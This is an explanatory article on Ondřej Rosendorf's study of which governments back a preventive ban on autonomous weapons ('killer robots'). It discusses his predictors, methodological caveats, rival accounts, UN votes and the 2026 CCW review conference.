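# Ondřej Rosendorf's study of which governments support a ban on killer robots

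## Why some governments want to ban a weapon in advance

In *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), an article in *Contemporary Security Policy*, the political scientist Ondřej Rosendorf asks why about 30 states wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons before armies had fielded them widely, while many other states did not. "Support" here means a government's position in diplomacy, not public opinion.

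Rosendorf works on arms control and emerging technologies at IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, and received his doctorate from Charles University in Prague in 2024, according to the institute's profile *Dr. Ondřej Rosendorf*. In his master's thesis, *Campaign to stop 'killer robots'* (2018), he had already estimated what states wanted and predicted that the talks would most likely end in a moderate, hybrid form of regulation.

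### The weapons and the talks

An autonomous weapon, which opponents call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. This definition is close to one in a 2012 Pentagon document that the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* quotes. It excludes ordinary armed drones, because a pilot on the ground picks the target and decides when to fire.

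States have never agreed on whether some older systems count as killer robots. The Phalanx gun on warships can shoot at incoming missiles by itself when the crew switches it to automatic. The Israeli Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar station's emissions, then attacks the station. Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* attributes part of states' disagreement over regulation to the lack of a definition. A navy that relies on automatic guns could lose the use of them under a ban that defines killer robots broadly, but perhaps not under a narrower one.

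In preventive arms control, states agree to limit a military technology before militaries deploy it widely. The strictest such limit is a ban. Autonomous weapons seemed like candidates for a preventive ban in the 2010s because, according to the Arms Control Association article, only precursors and technology demonstrators existed.

The push for a ban came from outside government. In October 2012, Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and five other non-governmental organizations founded a coalition to demand one, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigners Kit* (2020). States first debated the issue at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva in May 2013. In 2014 they moved the discussion to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that had 127 parties by July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian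 Law. The CCW has separate protocols for particular weapons. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people, and campaigners had that precedent in mind.

The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others want. Human Rights Watch (2020) counted eight CCW meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2019 and accused mainly Russia and the United States of blocking progress. The expert group that conducts the talks has a mandate only until the end of 2026, which SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, called a critical juncture.

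In his thesis, Rosendorf predicted that the likely result of the UN debates was a moderately binding mix of rules, such as a framework convention or a moratorium. He estimated states' preferences using content analysis, a systematic coding of texts, and then applied the median voter theorem. The theorem assumes that voters' ideal outcomes lie along one line, here roughly from no new rules to a complete ban, and that everyone prefers outcomes nearer to their own ideal. Under those assumptions, the middle voter's ideal defeats any alternative in a majority vote. But the CCW decides by consensus, so the outcome there depends on the least willing state, and the middle one has no special power. The prediction therefore suits a body that votes, like the UN General Assembly, better than it suits the CCW.

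### The thirty states

By August 2020, 97 countries had publicly set out their views on autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch listed 30 of them as calling for a ban:

- Latin America: Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru and Venezuela
- Africa: Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Ghana, Morocco, Namibia, Uganda and Zimbabwe
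- The Middle East and the rest of Asia: China, Iraq, Jordan, Pakistan and the State of Palestine
- Europe: Austria and the Holy See

Namibia was the last to join the list of governments supporting a ban, in October 2019, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *New European poll shows 73% favour banning killer robots*. Half of the governments on the list are Latin American, and none belongs to NATO. China is on the list, but it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development or production. Human Rights Watch found this unsurprising, given that China is among the countries most advanced in pursuing them.

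Rosendorf studies support for a ban, which is a narrower position than support for new law. Most of the 97 countries favored some treaty to preserve human control over the use of force. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that may combine prohibitions with regulation. A government could back that proposal without joining the 30 that wanted a ban.

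### From military innovation to support for a ban

Military innovation is the development and adoption of new weapons and new ways of fighting with them. Rosendorf treats preventive arms control as a response to an innovation that a state expects. He proposes that states prefer preventive arms control when they lack the incentive to pursue the innovation or the capacity to do so, meaning the money and technology to develop or acquire the weapon.

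A new weapon benefits some states more than others. States that can field it early may gain faster reactions, or machines that keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link. A state without the money or engineers to build it can expect to face enemies that have it. That state could look for a cheap countermeasure or rely on an ally for protection, but either option has drawbacks. An early ban would stop its rivals from getting the weapon, and the state would lose nothing because it was never going to have the weapon itself. A ban is harder to agree on later, because states that have already paid for the weapon and trained units to use it have more to give up.

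A simple calculation (not Rosendorf's own) shows the limits of this reasoning. Suppose a state gains *b* from having the weapon, spends *c* to acquire it, and suffers harm *h* from facing others who have it. Suppose also that a ban works perfectly and leaves every state with a payoff of zero.

- If *c* is greater than *b*, the state will not acquire the weapon. Without a ban it ends up at −*h*, so it prefers the ban whenever *h* is above zero.
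- If *b* is greater than *c*, the state acquires the weapon and ends up at *b* − *c* − *h*. It prefers the ban only if *h* is greater than *b* − *c*.

Capacity affects *c*, and incentive affects *b*. In the first case, weakness alone does not produce support. A poor country with no likely enemy has an *h* close to zero and little reason to speak up in Geneva, which may be part of why about half of the world's states had taken no public position by 2020. In the second case, strong states may also want limits. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defenses in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, although no other country was better able to build them. Each had reason to fear that the other's defenses would weaken its own deterrent.

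Assuming a perfect ban is optimistic, because inspectors would have to tell an autonomous weapon from a remotely piloted one by its software. Dropping that assumption mostly strengthens Rosendorf's case. A state that could never build the weapon gives up nothing by signing a treaty that is hard to enforce, but a state that could build it might be left very vulnerable if it complies while a rival cheats.

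Older attempts to restrict weapons in advance suggest that a government's incentives can matter more than its capacity. In 1899 a conference at The Hague prohibited dropping explosives from balloons for five years, when no country had got far with aircraft as offensive weapons. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made advances in aeronautics, and they opposed renewing the ban. Britain had refused to ratify the original prohibition but backed an extension in 1907 because air power threatened its naval advantage. Britain had plenty of money and engineers. So did Sweden and Switzerland, which led the campaign against blinding lasers in the 1980s and 1990s. That campaign succeeded partly because governments saw little military use for the weapon.

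Rosendorf's argument can account for rich states that support a ban, since a state needs to lack only the means or the incentive to build the weapon, not both. But unless researchers define "incentive" by something observable beforehand, they can say that any rich state supporting a ban had no incentive, and no case could count against the theory.

### What the argument predicts

Wealth and technology give the clearest predictions. The richer or more technologically advanced a state is, the more it stands to gain from a new weapon and the less it should want a ban. Rosendorf's comparison of states suggests that this is so. But the prediction depends on the weapon staying expensive, and autonomy relies largely on software, which spreads more easily than ships or missiles. If poor states could afford useful autonomous weapons, those facing stronger enemies might see them as an opportunity,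 and the link between poverty and support for a ban would weaken or even reverse.

Rosendorf reports that democracies and autocracies are both less likely to support a ban than mixed regimes, which fall between the two. This pattern is harder to explain, but other writers on autonomous weapons have suggested why both democracies and autocracies might want them.

Democracies usually want autonomous weapons because they reduce casualties. Elected leaders lose votes when soldiers die, and replacing soldiers with machines removes that risk. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that having fewer deaths on one's own side makes offensive war less politically risky, and reduces the backlash at home when the enemy is much weaker. An article in the security magazine War on the Rocks adds that a state could sustain a small war for longer,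 since the public is unlikely to protest to bring machines home.

Autocrats have a different problem with soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may back a rival. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on an international relations blog, observes that a ruler with autonomous weapons need not worry that they will stop supporting a policy or ask for more pay. The post considers the objection that surveillance and terror rarely work for long and that people eventually rise up, but argues that some regimes could still survive through automated violence, depending on their resources, foreign aid and technology.

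These arguments concern what leaders could want, and they do not establish what motivated any government's position in Geneva. They also do not explain why mixed regimes would have the weakest incentive to want the weapon. A mixed regime may hold elections that casualties could swing and also depend on troops to stay in power, so it might feel both pressures. If the fear of casualties rises in a straight line as a country becomes more democratic, and the fear of disloyal soldiers falls in a straight line, their sum is also a straight line, with no dip in the middle. Mixed regimes have the weakest incentive only if each motive is concentrated near its own end of the scale from autocracy to democracy, so that a half-democratic government feels much less than half of a full democracy's aversion to casualties. That could well be true, but it is a stronger claim than saying that democracies and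 autocracies each have a reason to want the weapon, and it needs separate evidence.

Humanitarian orientation, a state's commitment to humanitarian goals in its foreign policy, should raise support for a ban. In the arithmetic above, it lowers *b*, because a government that finds the weapon repugnant values owning it less, and raises *h*, because the government objects to anyone having it. A wealthy state could therefore support a ban for humanitarian reasons, while a poor one might do so because it is weak. Austria, the only European Union member among the 30, is a plausible example of a wealthy state with humanitarian reasons.

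Rosendorf's last predictor is socialization in arms control regimes, the degree to which a state has joined particular arms control agreements and adopted their norms. Diplomats who have spent years defending one prohibition can reuse their arguments for the next. Campaigners rely on this when they compare a new weapon to a banned one, as those who wanted to ban blinding lasers did with the gas of the First World War. That analogy works best on governments that already accept the ban on gas. But a state's treaty record may also reflect its earlier interests. Renouncing landmines was easy for a country that had little use for them, and the same country may have little use for autonomous weapons. In that case, joining earlier treaties would correlate with supporting a new ban even if officials had not adopted the treaties' norms.

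### A rival account: leaders who expect to be overtaken

Justin Key Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asks in *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, last revised in May 2026) why states usually restrict technologies that somebody already has and rarely restrict those still to come. Canfil's explanation is secrecy. A leading state hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but when states hide their programs, none of them can judge how far ahead it is. By the time the leading state learns that another is catching up, the technology is already emerging or deployed, and the leading state is caught in a competition it cannot win.

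Early limits on a weapon would spare a leading state the competition that follows when rivals catch up. Canfil argues that such limits are politically attractive only to unusually farsighted states with reason to suspect that their lead will be short. Canfil develops this argument in a formal model of learning and tests it on two little-known cases, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and on original data on anticipatory agreements since 1850.

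Rosendorf and Canfil agree that a leading state that feels secure will oppose limits. They disagree about a leading state that sees its advantage slipping. Based on Rosendorf's predictors, it is unlikely to support a ban because it is still rich and technologically strong, while Canfil sees it as the only kind of state that finds early control appealing. Their accounts also differ on states that are behind. In Rosendorf's account, these states have a reason to want a ban. Canfil's logic suggests that this is true only of those with no hope of catching up, since a state that is catching up fast would be agreeing to stop just as it drew level.

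Both accounts could still be right, because Rosendorf explains which governments ask for a ban, while Canfil explains when anticipatory control comes about. A restriction that matters needs the consent of states able to build the weapon. Thirty governments with little to lose can ask for a ban for years without getting one, especially under a consensus rule. In a line from the article's conclusion, quoted in posts collected by the tracking service Altmetric, Rosendorf names Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States among the countries whose participation matters most. These governments would have to adopt the view of Canfil's farsighted leader. Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler had reached a similar position in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, arguing from the history of missile defense that preventive arms control of automated warfare is feasible, provided that the leading states learn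 what they stand to lose from competition.

Neither account fully explains China's position. Its capacity should have kept it off the list of 30, and a state that truly expected to lose a race would want to stop development as well as use. A ban on use alone would have let China keep building the weapons while creating a legal obstacle to their deployment by any state, including China. China may have been hedging because it was unsure where it stood, which would fit Canfil's account, or making a gesture that required a capable state to give up almost nothing, which would fit Rosendorf's.

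Rosendorf's theory is also easier to test than Canfil's. Outsiders can measure a state's wealth and technology, but how long a government expects its lead to last is usually secret, and by Canfil's argument the government may not know either. A comparison of many states at one point in time can therefore test Rosendorf's predictions directly. It could not distinguish a leading state that fears losing its lead, as Canfil describes, from other rich countries that support a ban for no visible reason.

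## The comparison of national positions: data, predictors and results

Rosendorf tests the argument on a cross-sectional dataset, which compares many countries' positions on the ban at one point in time. In such a dataset, each country is a row, one column records whether its government supports a ban, and the other columns hold the predictors.

The abstract of *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* gives the direction of each result but not its size. Support becomes less likely as a state's financial and technological capacities grow. Democracies and autocracies are both less likely to support a ban than mixed regimes. States with a strong humanitarian orientation or high socialization in "specific arms control regimes" are more likely to support one.

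Rosendorf's theory depends most on the capacity result. That result is also the hardest to attribute to reverse causation, since opposing killer robots does not make a country poor. The socialization result is easier to doubt, because a government's preference for restricting weapons could explain both the treaties it has joined and its support for a ban.

The word "specific" suggests that some arms control regimes matter more than others. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a good candidate. In its 2020 survey of the 97 countries that had stated their views, Human Rights Watch found that eight of the 30 supporters had cited that ban as a precedent and none of the other 67 countries had. But one of the eight, Egypt, was not a party to the CCW, the treaty that contains the laser ban. Either Egyptian diplomats had absorbed a norm without joining the treaty or they just found the precedent useful,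 and counting the treaties Egypt had ratified would not show which.

### From a regression to a probability

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with each predictor while holding the others fixed. When the outcome is yes or no, a straight line works badly because it can predict probabilities below zero or above one. Researchers therefore often use logistic regression, which adds up the predictors' effects on the log-odds. If *p* is the probability of support, the log-odds *L* are the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). The formula 1/(1 + *e*^−*L*) converts them back into a probability.

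This example uses invented numbers to show how that could produce Rosendorf's regime result. Each country has a regime score *R* from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and its log-odds of support are −1 − 0.02*R*².

| Regime score | Log-odds | Odds | Probability of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mixed regime) | −1.0 | 0.37 | 27% |
| −5 or 5 | −1.5 | 0.22 | 18% |
| −10 or 10 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 5% |

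Squaring *R* makes the two ends of the scale behave alike. Without the squared term, the model could only rise or fall steadily from autocracy to democracy. Fitted to a symmetrical hump like this one, the line would be roughly flat, and a researcher might conclude that regime type made no difference. But with the squared term, the fitted curve could turn down at the democratic end even if support rose steeply from autocracy to the middle and then leveled off. Checking the democratic half of the scale separately would show whether this had happened.

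In the same model, how much "less likely" a wealthier country is to support a ban depends on its starting probability. Suppose each step up in wealth subtracts 0.8 from the log-odds, which cuts the odds by a little more than half. One step lowers the probability of support from 27% to 14% for a mixed regime, a fall of 13 percentage points, but only from about 5% to 2% for a full democracy or autocracy, even though the coefficient is the same.

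### Who counts as a supporter

Only about 30 of roughly 195 states (15%) support a ban, so a handful of coding decisions can change a result, and several governments are hard to code. Germany's foreign minister called for a ban in 2018, and Belgium's parliament endorsed a ban on use the same year. Finland's governing coalition adopted a platform in 2019 that sought to ban weapons based on artificial intelligence, and Canada's prime minister told the foreign minister to advance efforts toward a ban. Human Rights Watch left all four countries off its list of supporters, noting in each case that officials had not backed a new treaty. It included Bolivia because of a comment in 2015, the only one Bolivia had made on the subject.

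The four doubtful cases, Germany, Belgium, Finland and Canada, are all rich democracies. In the invented example, if 40 countries were at the democratic end of the scale, a 5% probability would mean two supporters. Recoding the four as supporters would raise that to six, or 15%. This would remove nearly half of the difference between full democracies and mixed regimes and weaken the capacity result too.

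Group statements also make national positions hard to code. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) credited the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 125 mostly developing countries, with calling for a ban since 2018. Counting every member would raise support from 15% of the world's states to around two-thirds. But in its paper the bloc asked for "prohibitions and regulations", which is less than a full ban, and India, a member, maintains that existing law is enough, so coding by bloc would mostly measure membership. Coding firm opposition instead of support would leave even fewer cases, since the campaign counted fewer than ten states firmly against a new treaty.

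A yes-or-no column also merges governments that want different things. The Lieber Institute distinguishes between states that would rely on existing law, states that want a ban, and states that want a treaty banning some uses and regulating others. South Africa wanted a treaty to regulate the weapons and the United States wanted no treaty, but neither supported a ban, so the column groups them together. A graded measure would separate them. Onderco and Vignoli (2024), in *Regional socialization and disarmament preferences*, analyzed texts by computer to measure the positions of participants at two meetings of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Doing the same for autonomous weapons would avoid some all-or-nothing decisions, but it would need enough text from each government, and Bolivia would again be a problem.

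### The states that said nothing

Half of the world's governments had not spoken on the issue. A researcher can count them as non-supporters or leave them out, and the choice especially affects the capacity result. Nearly every European government had spoken, so the silent states were mostly in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific, and many of them are poor. European countries made up 35 of the 67 that spoke without calling for a ban.

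Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 50 of the 97 countries that spoke are poor and 25 of those support a ban, while only 5 of the 47 rich ones do. Support is then 50% among the poor countries and 11% among the rich. Counting the 98 silent countries, 80 of them poor, as non-supporters lowers support to 19% among the poor and 8% among the rich, so the gap shrinks from 39 points to 11. A link between low capacity and support is more impressive if it holds across all 195 states than if it appears only among those that spoke.

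Counting silent states as opponents and leaving them out both have problems. A silent state does not necessarily oppose a ban, and a small foreign ministry may have nobody to send to Geneva. Bangladesh sent delegates to the 2019 talks, but they made no statements. Leaving silent states out limits the comparison to governments with the staff or the interest to take part, and both probably depend on capacity.

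### Predictors that overlap

Rich countries tend to have advanced technology, and many are also long-standing democracies that give a lot of foreign aid. To separate these influences, a regression needs countries that combine them in unusual ways, such as poor democracies or rich autocracies that care about humanitarian goals, but there are few such autocracies. When predictors are correlated, the model may still predict support well, but its estimate for each predictor becomes imprecise, and adding or dropping a few countries can change which predictor appears to matter.

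A common rule of thumb, which statisticians dispute, is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per coefficient, so thirty supporters would allow three coefficients. Rosendorf's predictors would require at least six if financial and technological capacity enter separately and regime type needs both a score and its square. That leaves at most five supporters per coefficient. The results could still be right, but the more detailed ones, especially the regime pattern, deserve less confidence than the general finding that stronger states are less keen on a ban.

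### One point in time

A snapshot of which governments support a ban depends heavily on its date. According to Human Rights Watch, nine governments had called for a ban by the end of 2015, three of them Latin American. Ten more did so in 2016, nine of them Latin American. All ten announced their positions in April or December, months when CCW delegations were meeting in Geneva.

Nine Latin American governments announced support for a ban in 2016. Rosendorf's predictors, such as wealth and democracy, might explain why these governments were open to a ban, but they change too slowly to explain why so many acted in the same year. It is more likely that neighbors influenced each other or that campaigners persuaded several delegations at once. Governments in the region had already coordinated on the issue in 2013, when Argentina delivered a joint Latin American and Caribbean statement on the weapons.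 If governments did copy each other, the nine announcements provide less evidence than nine independent decisions would, and a regression that treats them as independent will make its results look more certain than they are.

Research on armed drones gives reason for caution about Rosendorf's regime result. An earlier analysis had found democracies and autocracies more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones. This is consistent with Rosendorf's finding that support for a ban peaks among mixed regimes, and it fits the idea that democracies and autocracies both have reasons to want such weapons. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *A global time-series analysis of armed uninhabited aerial vehicle proliferation*, then followed countries from 1994 to 2019. They found that regime type had no significant effect up to 2010, after which non-democracies became significantly more likely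 to pursue and obtain armed drones. A government that wants one weapon need not oppose limits on another. Still, if the link between regime type and drones changed that much, the higher support for a ban among mixed regimes could also be limited to a particular period. Testing this would require repeated observations of the same governments.

### Austria, Pakistan and China

Three supporters show where the general pattern helps and where it runs out. The choice of these cases is not Rosendorf's.

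Austria called for a ban in April 2018, although it is rich and fully democratic, and both traits should make it an unlikely supporter. It later put forward UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots (2025) report. Its humanitarian reputation does not fully explain this, because Ireland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland have similar reputations and none of them had called for a ban by August 2020. If a model gave each of these five countries a 20% chance of supporting a ban, the expected number of supporters would be one, but the model would not show why it was Austria. Explaining that would require studying Austrian ministers and officials, and what they thought they could achieve.

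Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban, in May 2013. It is much poorer than Austria, so its support fits the capacity result. But Pakistan builds nuclear weapons, so it could probably build an armed robot eventually. It lacks the means to keep up with India, which was already using artificial intelligence to run drone swarms and support intelligence work, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*. A measure of national wealth or technology would treat Pakistan like any other country at its level, including those with no dangerous neighbor. Comparing each state's capacity with that of its main rival would fit the theory better, because a state's fear of the weapon depends on who else will have it.

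Pakistan is also an odd example of a state socialized by arms control, because it has joined neither the treaty banning landmines nor the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its diplomats called autonomous weapons both unethical and destabilizing, and they may have meant both. But rivalry with India explains Pakistan's position at least as well as humanitarian concern does, and it also explains why Pakistan spoke up first.

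The main difficulty with China is how to code its position. In April 2018 it called for a ban only on the use of autonomous weapons, and by August 2020 it had not explicitly repeated that call. According to the Arms Control Association, China also defines these weapons so narrowly that its ban would exclude those likely to be used.

Coding China as a supporter puts one of the world's largest economies and most advanced militaries among states that are mostly much weaker. Such an extreme case can greatly affect an estimate, especially if the researcher measures capacity in raw dollars instead of on a logarithmic scale, which compresses the gap between large and small economies. The effect works against Rosendorf's hypothesis, because a very capable supporter makes capacity seem less of an obstacle to support. Recoding China as a non-supporter, which is the more sensible reading of its position,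 would probably strengthen the capacity result.

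## How the study was received and what governments have done since

Rosendorf drew a lesson for campaigners from the gap between the states that want a ban and those able to build the weapons. He warned in the conclusion of *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* that bringing in Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States will be "exceedingly difficult" if campaigners keep insisting on prohibition. Frank Sauer, a political scientist who works on autonomous weapons, quoted that sentence when he shared the article on Twitter.

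Otherwise the response seems to have been modest. The other posts that Altmetric collected mostly share announcements by the journal and by Rosendorf. No one has published a prominent critique of the statistics or a well-known attempt to repeat the comparison with newer data, but that doesn't mean other researchers endorse the study.

### Whether to stop asking for a ban

Sauer had reason to like the sentence, because in 2020 he and Elvira Rosert had argued that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was copying earlier campaigns whose methods did not suit this weapon. They compared autonomous weapons with blinding lasers and antipersonnel landmines, looking at how campaigners described each weapon, whom they mobilized and which forum they chose. Autonomy is more abstract than blindness, which anyone can imagine, and it is less clear that a machine choosing its own targets must break the laws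 of war. Yet campaigners were relying on the argument that had worked against landmines, that the weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers.

Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners argue from human dignity instead, and seek a duty to keep weapons under human control rather than a ban. They also wanted campaigners to stay in the CCW and press for majority voting there, rather than take the issue to another forum.

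Rosendorf's theory gives some reason to doubt that replacing a ban with a duty to keep humans in control would win over the strongest opponents. The duty would also rule out every weapon that humans do not control, so a government that wants such weapons could not have them under either rule. But a duty is more flexible, because negotiators could require less supervision of a ship's gun that shoots down missiles than of a drone over a city. That might satisfy a navy that already owns such a gun.

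The United States at first opposed the ban on blinding lasers but became a leading supporter, which shows that a powerful state can change its position. The International Committee of the Red Cross held four expert meetings on the weapon between 1989 and 1991, and before the treaty was complete, the United States adopted its own policy of not using it. Persuasion seems to have mattered. But the United States also got the narrow ban it wanted, which covered only weapons designed to blind permanently and did not prohibit its other military lasers. The case fits Rosert and Sauer's confidence in strategy and Rosendorf's emphasis on interests about equally well.

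*When Stigmatization Does Not Work* (2023) blames the campaign's rhetoric. Stigmatizing a weapon means making it so shameful that governments give it up, and many scholars and activists assume that more stigma is always better. The article disputes this for autonomous weapons. It argues that they are a complicated category, and that campaigners got around the complexity by borrowing images from science fiction. This broadened the coalition and made people feel more threatened, but it did not lead to a prohibition. The article calls the problem "over-securitization", where "securitization" means presenting an issue as a grave threat that calls for exceptional measures. It suggests a calmer debate among experts, aimed at the minimum that all sides can accept.

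A decade without a treaty is weak evidence that the campaign's rhetoric failed. Rosert and Sauer note that governments almost unanimously credit the campaign with getting the weapons onto the UN's agenda, and a campaign with less dramatic rhetoric might have achieved less. If Rosendorf is right, no rhetoric would have persuaded the states that matter most.

The three works agree that demanding a complete ban is a poor strategy, but they differ on what to do instead. Majority voting could produce a strong treaty without the main military powers, while seeking only terms that every country accepts could keep those powers involved but place few limits on them. Rosendorf's warning about participation favors the weaker treaty, unless a treaty can also influence countries that don't join. Rosert and Sauer cite research suggesting that the landmine treaty did so. Whether a treaty on autonomous weapons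 would have the same effect depends on how useful armies find these weapons, which are probably harder to give up than mines.

Campaigners have moved away from a complete ban. Human Rights Watch has since set out a treaty that would prohibit systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and systems that target people, and would regulate all others. The four countries in Rosendorf's warning had refused to support treaty negotiations in November 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots*, and all four were still opposed in 2026. Rosendorf's expectation was therefore correct, although their continued refusal was fairly easy to predict in 2021.

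### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly needs only a majority to adopt a resolution. Its First Committee handles disarmament and votes on a draft before the full Assembly does.

| Vote | In favor | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
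| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

In 2023, 152 states voted in favor in the full Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on an effective altruism forum. The 2026 figure was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Small changes in these totals mean little. In 2024, the total rose from 161 in the committee to 166 in the full Assembly within a few weeks because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted in favor after not recording a yes in the committee.

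None of these votes was for a treaty or a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reports that in 2023 states only stressed an "urgent need" to address the challenges the weapons raise. In 2024 they arranged a UN meeting on the subject for the following year, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). In the 2025 resolution they went a little further and called on the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", in the wording of Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

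A government can vote for the resolution and still oppose new law. In December 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, while Estonia, India, Israel and Poland were among those that abstained. Lists published by Human Rights Watch show that the United States and South Korea did neither. Using this vote to measure support for a ban would therefore miss both countries, which are among the four that Rosendorf considered hardest to bring in.

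### From 30 states to about 127

Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, provides a closer measure by tracking each government's statements. In January 2026 its data showed 127 countries in favor, 12 against and 53 without a clear position (Fleck, 2026, *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons*). An earlier count from the same team, in *The Political Landscape* (2025), had 129 in favor, 12 against and 54 undecided. The earlier count covered 195 countries and the later one 192, so the drop from 129 to 127 does not necessarily mean that any country changed sides. By November 2026 the campaign counted 130 supporters (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

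The 127 governments are not directly comparable with the 30 that Human Rights Watch listed in 2020 as supporters of a ban. Fleck describes the 127 as supporters of a ban too, but *The Political Landscape* makes clear that the team counts support for a legally binding instrument, which need not be a full ban. The larger number therefore does not by itself refute the study's finding that support was concentrated among weaker states.

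The terms of an agreement can change whether a state accepts it, as the earlier calculation of gains and harms shows with invented numbers. Suppose a state would gain 10 from having autonomous weapons, after paying for them, and lose 8 from facing other countries' weapons. Without a treaty it ends up at 2. A perfect ban would leave it at 0, so it refuses. An agreement that prohibits the most alarming weapons and regulates the rest might preserve 8 of the gain and halve the harm to 4. The state would then end up at 4, so it accepts, although its wealth, technology and enemies have not changed.

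Most of the 97 governments that had spoken on the issue by 2020 already wanted some kind of treaty, and the number that did is the fairer baseline. Much of the growth in support since then probably came from countries that had been silent. By January 2026, just over a quarter of the world's states lacked a clear position, down from about half in 2020. Many of the silent countries were poor, so their support is roughly what Rosendorf would expect.

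Rosendorf's results also show which governments are more willing than others to support new law, not how many are willing. If every government became more supportive by the same amount, the number of willing governments would rise, but the most capable states would still be the least supportive.

Wealth and technology probably affect support for a binding instrument less than they affected support for a ban. In October 2026, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate such an instrument, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Those three are rich countries with large arms industries, and none was among the 30 that supported a ban. Britain did not join the call. Repeating Rosendorf's regression with support for a binding instrument as the outcome would show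 how much the link to wealth and technology weakens, with many more supporters to analyze.

### The twelve opponents

The 12 countries that Fleck lists as opponents are Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Half of them (Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United States) are rich and technologically advanced, so they fit the capacity result easily. Russia and India fit if capacity means a country's total resources, but less well if it means income per person. Poland is a middling case. Estonia is good at software, but has fewer than 1.5 million people and could hardly pay for a large weapons program alone. Belarus is neither rich nor a leader in military technology. North Korea is very poor, but it has built nuclear weapons by putting the army before everything else.

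Alliances might explain the awkward cases, but neither alliances nor fear of a neighbor works as a general rule. Ten of the 12 countries on the list are the United States, Russia or a treaty ally of one of them. An ally can hope to receive weapons it could not develop, and it may also want to avoid annoying its protector. Yet only four of NATO's 32 members are on the list. Estonia and Poland, which border Russia, are listed, but Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Norway also border Russia and are not.

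The 12 opposing countries fit the finding about regime type surprisingly well. Belarus, North Korea and Russia are autocracies, and the others are democracies, although some indices would class India as a mixed regime. If a third of the world's countries were mixed regimes (an assumption for illustration) and the 12 were drawn at random, the chance of finding no mixed regimes among them would be under 1%. With India counted as mixed, the chance of finding at most one would be about 5%. But I would call the pattern suggestive at most, because countries that follow Washington or Moscow are not independent draws, and Rosendorf measured lack of support rather than active opposition.

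### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert talks. The previous mandate for those talks, agreed in 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted by Human Rights Watch (2024). The Netherlands, which chaired the expert group, had been revising a draft since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

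Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Midway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

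*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the proposal shrank. Its publisher, Lex International, is an advocacy group, so its judgments are not neutral, but news agencies describe the same outcome. Russia began by blocking the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all of the plan's operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around disputed wording, and the United States and Russia were both weakening the text.

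On Friday night the majority gave up the commitment to a binding protocol. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, states had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

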